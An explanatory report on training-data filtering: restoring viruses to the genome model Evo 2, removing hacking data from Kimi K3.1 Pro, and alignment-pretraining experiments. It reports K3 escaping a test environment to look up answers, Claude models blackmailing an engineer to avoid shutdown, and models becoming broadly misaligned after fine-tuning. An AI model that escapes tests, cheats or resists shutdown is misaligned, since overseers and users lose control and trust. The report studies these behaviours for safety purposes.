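In autumn 2026 Kyle O'Brien, who led the filtering and pretraining work for the 2025 experiment, said that filtering alone was not enough to make open-weight models safe. An attacker can fine-tune the model on the missing material or include that material in the model's context. His paper had reported both limits, but he now thought it had presented filtering too favourably. He worried that companies would treat filtering as a complete solution, and expected even aggressive filtering to stop working as models became more capable.

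O'Brien had also changed his mind about how much the second limit mattered. In 2025 he had argued that if a model can find dangerous documents with a search tool, a person can use the same tool, so the model adds little. That was reasonable when people mostly used language models to answer questions. By 2026 he was using AI agents to run his experiments around the clock, and they helped him a great deal even though he could program well. An agent can be very useful to someone who already has the relevant knowledge, because it also does the work.

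His example comes from programming, where an agent can do almost the whole task on a computer. Agents may help less in biology, which also requires materials and manual skill. But much scientific work consists of reading, planning and interpreting results, and a filtered agent with the right documents could do some of that. The argument that a model adds little for someone who already has the documents is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, though nobody has measured how much weaker for biology.

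O'Brien wants developers of open-weight models to look for safeguards that stop a model from learning or using dangerous knowledge even after someone tampers with the model. He considers this an unsolved scientific problem that more filtering won't solve. His view is supported by tests so far, in which no method withstood fine-tuning combined with documents in the model's context.

Filtering can be worthwhile even if it only makes misuse harder. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process burdensome. EleutherAI hopes this will be enough to stop people who have little data. Many people who might misuse a model probably have neither a collection of specialist papers nor the skill to train a model on them, so a filter could keep them from getting the help they want.

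The weakness of this argument is that the missing knowledge may have to be restored only once. A skilled person who restores it can publish the altered weights for everyone else to download. People have already done this with refusals, and Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight language models have been fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Restoring a body of specialist knowledge is harder than removing refusals, and fewer people would want to do it, so the delay may be longer. But once someone publishes the restored model, the filter no longer protects against unskilled users.

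How long filtering delays misuse also depends on how the filtered model compares with others. The delay is almost zero if other open-weight models are equally good at biology, as they were when OpenAI released gpt-oss. If the filtered model is the best available, people with bad intentions have to wait until an unfiltered rival catches up or somebody teaches the filtered model the missing biology, whichever happens first. A developer four months ahead of its rivals can therefore delay the danger by at most four months, however thoroughly it filters, unless the rivals filter their data too.

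## Genome models trained without viruses

Filtering a language model's training data can delay misuse, partly because good documents on dangerous biology are hard to collect. Developers have also filtered viruses out of the training data for AI models that learn from DNA, but scientists publish viral genomes in open databases, so anyone can find what was removed. These models are therefore the most direct test of the argument that filtering delays misuse, and several research groups have tried to add the missing data back.

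### What Evo 2 learned

A genome is an organism's complete set of genetic instructions, usually written in the four chemical letters of DNA. A genome model learns to predict each letter from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. Its training data doesn't mark where the genes are or what they do. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes Evo 2, a model trained this way on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built it with the chip company Nvidia and released it in February 2025.

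Evolution tends to remove harmful mutations, so a genome model can help spot them. If changing one letter sharply lowers the probability the model assigns to a gene, the change is probably harmful. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) reports that Evo 2 was over 90% accurate at separating harmless from potentially harmful mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer. Evo 2 can also write new DNA, one letter at a time.

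Arc released Evo 2's weights, code and training data. Its chief technology officer compared the model to the core of an operating system, on which others would build their own applications. Arc therefore expected outsiders to adapt the model, and some would do so by training it further.

### What the developers left out

Brixi and colleagues did not want a freely available model to spread the ability "to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses", so they trained it without any viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi). They kept bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The fear behind the exclusion, as Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security described it to The New York Times (2026), is that somebody might ask a genome model for a more contagious or more lethal version of a known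 virus.

The exclusion had the intended effect. Evo 2 predicted the sequences of the excluded viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of how well the mutated proteins worked. When testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the results were effectively random. Evo 2 was still competitive with leading models at predicting the effects of mutations in human and bacterial proteins, so the exclusion did little to reduce its usefulness to most biologists.

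Nature published the paper a year after the preprint, according to Arc Institute's *Evo 2*. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on the published version, repeats the finding that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions for human viruses.

In its original announcement, Arc went further than the evidence by claiming that the scientists had "ensured that the model would not return productive answers" about these pathogens. In the preprint, the scientists were more careful and warned that further training for a particular task might get around the exclusion.

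### Putting the viruses back

Two groups tested that warning within about nine months of Evo 2's release. Both fine-tuned a smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model on public virus sequences.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) measured Evo 2's perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between at each step. DNA has four letters, so guessing gives a perplexity of 4. Evo 2 scored about 3.8 on the viruses excluded from its training data, barely better than guessing. After fine-tuning on just over a hundred virus genomes, it scored 2.2 on those genomes but 3.55 on twelve unseen ones. A comparison model fine-tuned on bacteriophages scored 3.73 on the same twelve, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the improvement was therefore on sequences the model had just trained on, so the results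 are only weak evidence that it had learned about such viruses in general.

Black and colleagues also tested whether the model could recognise mutations that help an unfamiliar virus evade antibodies. Given one mutation that does and one that doesn't, the fine-tuned model ranked them correctly 59% of the time. The original Evo 2 did no better than chance (50%), and an existing tool built for the purpose scored 80%. Fine-tuning closed less than a third of the gap between chance and that tool.

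*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predictions with laboratory measurements of mutated viral proteins. After fine-tuning, the average correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. That is still weak, but close to the result for an older protein model whose developers had not removed viruses from its training data. The fine-tuning took about 29 hours on an advanced chip, which would cost roughly $115 at $4 an hour.

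Wei and colleagues also tested how well the model predicted sequences of viruses missing from the new training data. Fine-tuning quickly improved its predictions for close relatives of the viruses it had trained on, but helped much less with distant ones. This supports the developers' decision to exclude so many viruses. If they had removed only the most dangerous viruses, Evo 2 could have learned about those from their relatives.

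Wei and colleagues also found that, even before fine-tuning, Evo 2's internal activity contained useful information about mutations in the excluded viruses. The developers missed this because they had tested only the model's outputs.

Neither group could compare the fine-tuned model with an Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, because no such model exists. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for protein models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, training models of five sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering barely changed predictions for non-viral proteins, but its effect on predictions for viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest size to the largest, the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations,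 compared with 99% as much for other proteins.

Restoring the largest model's predictions cost less than $80 in computing and used less than 0.5% as much data as pretraining. Larger models needed more fine-tuning, even as a share of pretraining, whereas Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as language models got larger. Maiwald and colleagues suggest that the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models, though a hundredfold increase would still leave it below $8,000.

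### Less skill needed

These costs don't include experts' time. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black tested how much of that expertise an AI agent could replace. Kamile Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no experience in biology, used Anthropic's Claude Code to repeat the experiment by Black and colleagues. It took her a weekend in March 2026 and cost about $760. The agent did most of the difficult work and never refused. Her fine-tuned model predicted unseen viruses somewhat better than the original Evo 2, but the difference was not statistically significant.

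The original experiment took an expert several weeks, but the agent wasn't the only reason for the difference. Other researchers had published helpful code in the meantime, and Lukosiute already knew how to work with AI models. Righetti and colleagues acknowledge both points but still think the agent made the task considerably easier, which is plausible given how much of it the agent did. A safeguard that relies on outsiders' lack of skill will get weaker as coding agents improve, even if nobody changes the model it protects.

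### Whether better prediction means danger

These experiments tested prediction, and none showed that a fine-tuned model could help somebody make a harmful virus. Black and colleagues say future work should also test whether such a model can write viable sequences. Maiwald and colleagues note that no benchmark yet translates scores like theirs into biological risk. Righetti and colleagues think the fine-tuned Evo 2 probably poses little risk, because other public models already do better at some tasks relevant to misuse.

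Average scores could also make a model look safer than it is. Black and colleagues point out that someone who wants to do harm can tolerate far more failures than someone developing a medicine. A model that is usually wrong could therefore still be dangerous if it occasionally produces something that works.

The best evidence about designing whole viruses comes from bacteriophages, which cannot infect people. In a study published in Science in August 2026, researchers from Stanford and the Arc Institute used Evo models to write new bacteriophage genomes. According to Gulf News' *Scientists use AI to design living viruses for the first time*, the models produced around 700,000 candidates. The researchers tested 285 of them in the laboratory, and 16 worked.

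That result required further training on bacteriophages and a laboratory to weed out the failures. eukaryote (2026), in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, compares the process to training a language model on many copies of one poem and then asking for a poem that starts the same way. The Oxford protein chemist Oliver Crook, who worked on both Black's and Maiwald's studies, said the new viruses were still closely related to a natural one. In Scripps News' *AI creates 16 new viruses from scratch, showing promise and drawing warnings*, the systems biologist Jordi García Ojalvo found it hard to imagine these models producing viable genomes "out-of-the-box".

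A genome model can help experts design a working virus of a well-studied kind. Nobody has publicly shown that a fine-tuned Evo 2 could do the same for the viruses its developers left out of training. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace* points out that to turn a design into a virus, somebody would still have to make the genetic material, assemble it correctly and test it, and that other people could intervene at each stage.

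### Why the exclusion was easy to undo

Outsiders could partly undo Evo 2's exclusion of virus genomes because the genomes were public, the weights were downloadable and fine-tuning was cheap. The public data probably mattered most. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50, so computing isn't a major obstacle with language models either. The main obstacle with those models is finding suitable documents.

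Producing a model's training data can cost far more than training the model. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train in 2021 and might cost as little as $50,000 today. The database of protein structures it learned from took decades of laboratory work and about $12 billion to produce. If a dataset like that were secret, other developers could not quickly recreate it, which is why some biosecurity researchers want to control access to the most dangerous new data.

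Because the weights were downloadable, the outsiders also didn't have to train a model from scratch. Training Evo 2 occupied more than 2,000 advanced chips for several months. If Arc had kept the weights on its own servers and controlled fine-tuning, anyone who wanted a similar model with the viruses included would have had to train one. But Arc would have lost much of the benefit of releasing an open model for other scientists to build on.

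The postponement argument was right that somebody would supply the missing information, but commercial competition had little to do with it. Safety researchers restored the data to test whether the protection would hold. The first published restoration came about eight months after Evo 2's release. That interval is a poor estimate of how long the protection lasted, because the work took weeks at most and somebody may have done it earlier without disclosing it.

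Excluding viruses from the training data probably did very little to delay the general threat from prediction, because better public prediction tools already existed. It may have delayed the design of whole viruses for longer, but nobody has measured that.

### The case for excluding viruses anyway

Brian Hie, one of Evo's developers, told reporters that his team "just wanted to be extra careful". Hanke, who helped show how easily outsiders could weaken the exclusion, called such caution "quite commendable", since developers receive no guidance. His praise is consistent with that finding because the exclusion still works against anyone who downloads the model and doesn't retrain it.

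The exclusion also takes very little away from most users. In one of Maiwald's tests, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the training entries. This had more than 60% of the effect of removing all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the entries.

Virologists bear most of the burden of excluding viruses from the training data. Black and colleagues warn that weakening these models could slow vaccine design, particularly during an epidemic. But a vaccine laboratory can restore the missing data about as cheaply as an attacker can, so the exclusion is only a modest burden on legitimate researchers and offers only modest protection.

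Righetti and colleagues recommend more durable protections, such as giving powerful biological models only to users whose identity the developer has checked. Other researchers at Johns Hopkins argued in Science that nobody should use AI to design the genomes of pathogens that infect eukaryotes. That would restrict how scientists use a model, regardless of its training data.

### What other developers have done

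Other general biological models also have restrictions on viruses. *Protein Set Transformer* notes that the developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, removed sequences from viruses and from officially listed dangerous agents from its training data. The public server for AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, instead blocks predictions for certain viral proteins.

Removing viruses from the training data would defeat the purpose of a model designed for virology. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*, the paper on the 2026 virus model LucaVirus, lists biosafety among the challenges that have limited the use of general models in virology.

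*Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale*, also from 2026, describes two models trained on data that included human pathogens. Their developers argue that the models are much less risky than Evo because they analyse sequences and do not write complete new ones. This distinction is reasonable but doesn't remove the concern, because Black, Wei and Maiwald tested only prediction and treated it as relevant to misuse in its own right. The developers of Protein Set Transformer kept viruses in its training data because only 0.2% of them infect humans, and they expected those to have little influence on the model.

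All these developers at least explained their decisions. More than 100 researchers have endorsed a commitment to test biological models for safety before release, but Righetti and colleagues report that developers ran such tests for fewer than 2.5% of releases.

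## Kimi K3.1 Pro: hacking data removed from an open-weight model

Most experiments with filtered language models used models with fewer than ten billion parameters. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion. Its maker, Moonshot AI, announced the model on 23 October 2026, said it had removed hacking-related material from the training data, and published the weights around 4 November. Unlike a research model, K3.1 Pro had to attract customers despite the restriction, because Moonshot sells it in competition with the best closed models.

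### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot found hacking material in two stages of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and deleted it, but kept the general programming material, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. One stage was mid-training, when a developer continues training on selected text after the main pretraining. The other was reinforcement learning, where some practice tasks involved looking for security flaws.

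That account omits pretraining. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which came out in July, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their models' data from the beginning, whereas Moonshot apparently withheld hacking data only from the further training of a model that already had some hacking skill. Abilities learned in pretraining are hard to remove later.

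Deleting a practice task also differs from deleting a document, because it mainly deprives the model of practice rather than facts. A model that practises diagnosing why programs crash will get better at finding crashes that an attacker can exploit, even if none of its tasks mentions security. Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, reports in the newsletter *AI Under Heaven* that Moonshot itself concluded that better general coding data had improved the model's hacking.

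### A small difference on a small test

Moonshot measured the effect with its own unpublished test, in which a model must find and exploit software flaws in a controlled environment. The released model solved 81.0% of the problems, and a similar version without the restrictions solved 90.5%. The released model therefore solved about a tenth fewer problems and failed twice as many.

Either description can be right, depending on the attack. Suppose a model's chance of exploiting any given flaw equals its test score, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who can try three flaws and needs only one to work will succeed 99.3% of the time with the filtered model and 99.9% with the unfiltered one. If the attack needs ten exploits in a row, it will succeed 12% of the time with the filtered model and 37% with the unfiltered one. Filtering therefore hardly affects the first attack but prevents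 about two-thirds of the second attack's successes. Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which would reduce the protection.

The test probably has only 21 problems, because Moonshot has given scores for five models and each is a multiple of 1/21.

| Model | Score on Moonshot's test | Problems solved, if there are 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
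| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the restrictions | 90.5% | 19 |

If so, filtering lowered the model's score by two problems. Two equally skilled models, each with an 86% chance of solving each problem, would differ by at least two about half the time. A lower score is what one would expect from filtering, but this result is poor evidence of how large the effect was. The two versions may also have differed in other ways, since AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes them only as "similar".

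### Slower growth

K3.1 Pro solved more than twice as many problems as K3, even after the filtering. Its score rose by 48 percentage points. It would have risen by 57 without the filtering, which therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement.

K3 came out 99 days before K3.1 Pro. If the unfiltered score rose steadily over that time, filtering set the model back by about 16 days. A steady rise is unlikely, because scores are harder to improve as they approach 100%. If the odds of solving a problem grew at a constant rate instead, the setback was about 27 days. Both estimates are very rough, because they rest on a difference of perhaps two problems. Still, both are well short of the four to seven months by which AISI thinks open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking.

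Colville concludes that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while general coding keeps improving. This seems right, but it doesn't mean Moonshot should have skipped the filtering. The company was going to release a successor to K3 anyway, and an unfiltered one would presumably have been a little more dangerous. Filtering made K3.1 Pro less of a threat than it would otherwise have been, though the total threat from Moonshot's models still grew.

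Hacking is harder to filter out than specialist biology, because much of it is ordinary programming put to another use. Moonshot could presumably have weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking further by removing some of its general coding data, but its customers pay for coding. Removing the openly hacking-related tasks does little harm to the model's coding ability, and each further cut would do more.

The first cut to the data does seem to have done little damage to the model's other abilities. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Moonshot reports 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Some independent support comes from the evaluation company Arena, which ranked K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家. The ranking used more than 17,500 sessions in which people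 gave AI agents real work. Measuring the effect of filtering directly would also require the unfiltered version's scores on general coding.

### What outside testers found

In July, the British and American institutes tested K3 on ExploitBench, a public set of 41 known flaws in Chrome. According to their joint assessment (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), K3 never ran arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The leading American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

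The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, whereas the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3's safeguards did not stop any of these attempts.

Moonshot reports that K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% on ExploitBench, compared with the 32% the institutes measured for K3. Moonshot may have run the test differently, but if the figures are comparable, the filtered model more than doubled its predecessor's score in three months. It still trailed the best closed models. In Moonshot's table, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.0% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%.

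Colville reports that K3.1 Pro scored higher than any other open-weight model on hacking tests run by Artificial Analysis, an independent company, and that it refused no questions on safety grounds, unlike Alibaba's Qwen models. Moonshot can still monitor customers who use the model through its service. For people who download the weights, the main safeguard seems to be the missing training data, which provides modest protection.

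The filtering also does little to protect against loss of control. In August, K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a test's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing hacking data takes away some of the skill a model could use to escape, but doesn't make it less inclined to cheat. K3.1 Pro is a better hacker than K3 despite the filtering, so it is probably harder to contain unless Moonshot also improved the model's behavior.

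### DeepSeek's higher score

Moonshot's table contains strong evidence for the postponement argument. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model from another Chinese company, scored 85.7% on the same hacking test. Someone who wants a working exploit and finds K3.1 Pro inadequate can download DeepSeek's model. Judging by this test, Moonshot caused no delay, because DeepSeek had supplied the missing skill before Moonshot finished withholding it.

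Other evidence suggests that DeepSeek's model is a realistic substitute. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison by the Israeli firm A Security, which built new web applications with 14 planted flaws each, so the applications could not have been in any model's training data. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at 81 cents per confirmed flaw. The five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI did worse and cost at least $9.54 per flaw. The costs leave out some parts of a full scan, and the comparison did not include K3.1 Pro. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had already used one of DeepSeek's models to attack organisations in 14 countries.

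It is unclear whether DeepSeek filtered V4.1 Flash's training data. At a conference in early November, one of its researchers said the company was exploring limits on some capabilities, which suggests any restrictions were at most partial. If DeepSeek did filter the data, Moonshot's table compares two restricted models, and an unrestricted one might be more dangerous than either.

DeepSeek's lead is probably one problem, so it could also be luck. Without filtering, K3.1 Pro would have been one problem ahead of DeepSeek. On Moonshot's test, filtering therefore moved K3.1 Pro from first to second among the open-weight models listed, which makes very little difference to anyone trying to break into a computer.

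DeepSeek's model may be a worse substitute for longer attacks. Breaking into a company's network means running many commands, reading the results and correcting mistakes, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 42.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, against K3.1 Pro's 65.7%. Artificial Analysis also ranked K3.1 Pro higher in hacking. If K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model for such attacks, any weakness that filtering caused in this area could delay attackers. Moonshot's published comparison covers only exploits, so it doesn't show how large that weakness is.

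### Who can undo the filtering

Moonshot's licence allows people to modify and retrain K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. However, the model's size makes retraining difficult. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. Holding even the compressed version would take 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and training it would take considerably more. Restoring the missing practice would therefore cost far more than the roughly $115 it took to retrain the genome model Evo 2 on viruses.

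Attackers also have less reason to try, because the unfiltered version was only slightly better. They might gain as much by running the released model several times. They could also give it manuals and reports of known flaws, since its context holds up to a million tokens. Because other companies may host the model, an attacker could rent access instead of buying chips to run it. A large hosting company might watch for misuse, but one set up to serve criminals would not.

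### The standard Moonshot set itself

Moonshot said that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This standard concerns how much one developer adds to the total danger, which is the right thing to consider if other models are available anyway. It is also a weak constraint, because a developer can match its rivals in everything else and be only slightly behind them in hacking.

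An open-weight model can stay just behind the "absolute" frontier and still give attackers much more than they had before. Moonshot points out that K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than the best closed models, so it evidently counts those as part of the frontier. Colville reports that K3.1 Pro is three percentage points behind Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key hacking test. But most attackers cannot make full use of the best closed models, because the companies that make them block dangerous requests and can close accounts. Ding and Anderson, reporting for Bloomberg, note that Anthropic has made its earlier Mythos Preview model available only to selected organisations for defensive work.

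By October the standard hardly restricted anything on ExploitBench, because GPT-6 Astra had scored 100%. No open-weight model could do better than that.

A stricter standard would require a new model to be no better at hacking than the best one attackers can already download. K3.1 Pro meets this standard on Moonshot's test, where DeepSeek is ahead, but not on Artificial Analysis's. Because the outcome depends on the test, Moonshot would need to choose the tests before seeing the results, or let somebody else choose them. The hacking ability of the best open-weight model would stop rising if every developer followed this standard, but if one broke it, the others could then match its model without breaking the standard themselves.

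Even the stricter standard leaves out price and convenience. A second model with the same hacking ability can still increase misuse if it is cheaper to run or refuses fewer requests. K3.1 Pro refused no requests in Artificial Analysis's tests, but it needs far more hardware than most criminals own.

Moonshot also argues that open-weight models improve security because they let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot acknowledged K3.1 Pro can still identify security flaws. Defenders need that ability as much as attackers do, so filtering it out more thoroughly would have hurt both. Defenders also have to find and repair the flaws before attackers use them, and they get no head start when everybody can download the model on the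 same day.

### Tencent, Alibaba and Z.ai

Other Chinese developers took precautions at about the same time. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, said that models would become good enough at hacking, and soon at biology, to do real harm. The reduction will be harder to undo if Tencent left the skills out of training than if it only taught the model to refuse.

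Alibaba introduced the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. This protects better than filtering, because outsiders cannot retrain the model and Alibaba can watch how customers use it. It also burdens users more. Qwen is one of the most downloaded families of open-weight models, and researchers and businesses that rely on it will have to use older versions or pay for access. Alibaba may have welcomed the revenue, so the decision is only weak evidence that a company will give up something valuable for safety.

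Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August, Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. Developers ought to use a delay this way, because once a flaw is repaired, attackers can't exploit it with any model, including DeepSeek's. Filtering K3.1 Pro and withholding Qwen's weights protect people only from those two models. However, Z.ai's method can't help with flaws that nobody found or that their owners didn't repair.

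Ding and Anderson connect the new caution to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of AI tools for serious cyberattacks. If that explanation is right, the developers' decisions were not independent, and a forecast that assumes each developer might independently abandon its restrictions will underestimate how long the restrictions last. Moonshot's filtering would then become more useful as its rivals adopted similar measures. Attackers could still use DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, though, because nobody can recall the existing copies.

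## Leaving writing about dangerous AI out of training data

Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro reduced its skill but not any inclination to misbehave. Some researchers instead want to filter training data to make models less inclined to act against their operators' wishes. They would remove writing about AI, especially stories and articles in which AIs deceive people, seize power or resist being switched off.

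### How writing about AI could shape an AI

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text, including what different characters are likely to say and do. Developers then turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training, and often tell it in its instructions that it is an AI. If most of the AIs in its training data lie and scheme, the model may predict that an AI in its position would too. Because its output consists of such predictions, it may then lie and scheme itself. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where "misalignment" means aims or conduct that conflict with what the developer intended.

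Many of the bad examples come from science fiction. Others come from AI safety researchers, who describe in detail how an AI might fool its testers. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher whose 2025 essay helped popularise the hypothesis, still called it "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

Anthropic has used the hypothesis to explain why its Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's view that the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

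The published evidence for that view is less direct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that one Claude model misbehaved more when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. They infer that the model fell back on general expectations from pretraining when its safety training didn't cover the situation. But they also think Claude treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story, and human characters in such stories blackmail people too.

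### The alignment pretraining experiment

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models that differed mainly in the text about AI in their training data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and cost about $35,000 to train. Kyle O'Brien, who led the biology filtering experiment, also worked on this one, and the unfiltered model was made by further training a model from that study.

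The filter deleted any document that contained a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language model", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the mid-training data. The researchers preferred to delete too much rather than too little, so the filter also removed harmless material, such as a news report on a public meeting about the ethics of military AI.

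Two other models were trained on the unfiltered data plus millions of artificial documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's extra documents showed AIs misbehaving when the stakes were high, while the other's showed AIs behaving well in similar situations, often after considering and rejecting the bad option.

The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the official specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Most of the questions came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the artificial documents covered the same situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers wrote no documents for those.

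The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. For the last column, the models had been through post-training and their instructions said "You are an AI assistant."

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% |
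| Unfiltered, good examples added | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Filtered, good examples added | 4% | 4% | 11% |

Choosing answers at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% suggests that it favored good conduct only slightly. Part of that score may reflect inconsistency, because each question appeared with its answers in both orders, and a model that always picked the first answer would also score 50%. Tice and colleagues found that answer order affected the unfiltered model's choices more than those of the other models they trained, though the bias was small. Filtering may therefore have made the answers slightly more consistent as well as better.

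The filter also removed nearly all writing about AI, whether hostile, neutral or admiring, so the 14-point improvement doesn't show that the hostile writing caused the problem. Adding bad examples is a more direct test. It showed that they can affect a model's answers, but that the effect depends heavily on when they are added. The rate initially rose by six points on the article questions and hardly at all on the textbook ones. When the researchers added the bad examples only in mid-training, however, the rate on the article questions reached 67%, and when they added them in a final stage after that, it reached 74%.

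### Removing bad examples or adding good ones

Only filtering restricts the model's information, and it had a much smaller effect than adding good examples. Before post-training, filtering lowered the rate of misaligned answers by 14 percentage points, while adding good examples lowered it by 36. When the good examples were already included, filtering lowered the rate by only another five points before post-training and two points after it. When the instructions didn't mention AI, the filtered model gave misaligned answers slightly more often than the unfiltered one after post-training (16% against 13%).

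A developer who can add examples of good AI behavior therefore gains little from also filtering the training data. These examples often describe the misconduct the AI decided against, so the best-behaved models in the experiment were trained on more text about bad conduct than the filtered model was.

Filtering alone still helped after post-training, by four to ten points depending on the instructions. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples added throughout its training then did better than the filtered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily if the model has already learned to recognise it. But models that received the bad examples late still chose the misaligned answer 47% of the time after post-training.

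These rates stayed roughly the same after the researchers trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions. But filtering did not reliably protect the models against harmful training. Earlier research had found that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad advice may start to behave badly in general, which is known as emergent misalignment. When Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, all of them became broadly misaligned.

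*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers a little evidence that pretraining data can affect later misalignment. In an artificial setting, raising the share of misaligned examples in pretraining from about a third to all of the data roughly doubled how far later misalignment spread on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%. It made little difference on the easiest task. However, no developer's training data contains nearly that much writing about dangerous AI.

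### Tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini. After ordinary pretraining, OpenAI trained one copy of the model on Tice's good examples and another on the bad ones. A third copy received neither. OpenAI then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, without any safety training.

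On Tice's own questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. That order did not hold consistently on more realistic tests. The copy trained on good examples was less prone to blackmail, but the one trained on bad examples did better on a broad test of concern for human well-being. When the models worked as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

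In the chat tests, the model behaved at least as well with either kind of document as it did with none. OpenAI suggests that training on writing about misalignment may make the subject more salient to a model, however the stories end. If so, removing such writing could do harm. But this explanation is a guess, and OpenAI tested only one set of documents.

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic had more success when they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and improvements of this kind survived reinforcement learning. The stories were not about blackmail, so the model had not just memorised the right answer to the test. Training on a small set of conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas also cut the average rate of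 misconduct in three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

The contrast with OpenAI's result may come from the documents. Anthropic found that explaining why an action is wrong works better than showing an AI avoiding it, and Tice's documents mostly describe particular choices. Both companies added text, so their results bear on whether training on text about AI can change a model's conduct, but they don't measure how much a large model would benefit from training on less of it.

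### Why an unfiltered rival matters less here

The postponement argument is weaker here than it was for hacking. Someone who wants to break into computers can switch from Kimi K3.1 Pro to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but hardly anybody wants an AI that will deceive them. If filtering makes one company's model less likely to act against its operators, those operators are safer even if no other company filters its training data.

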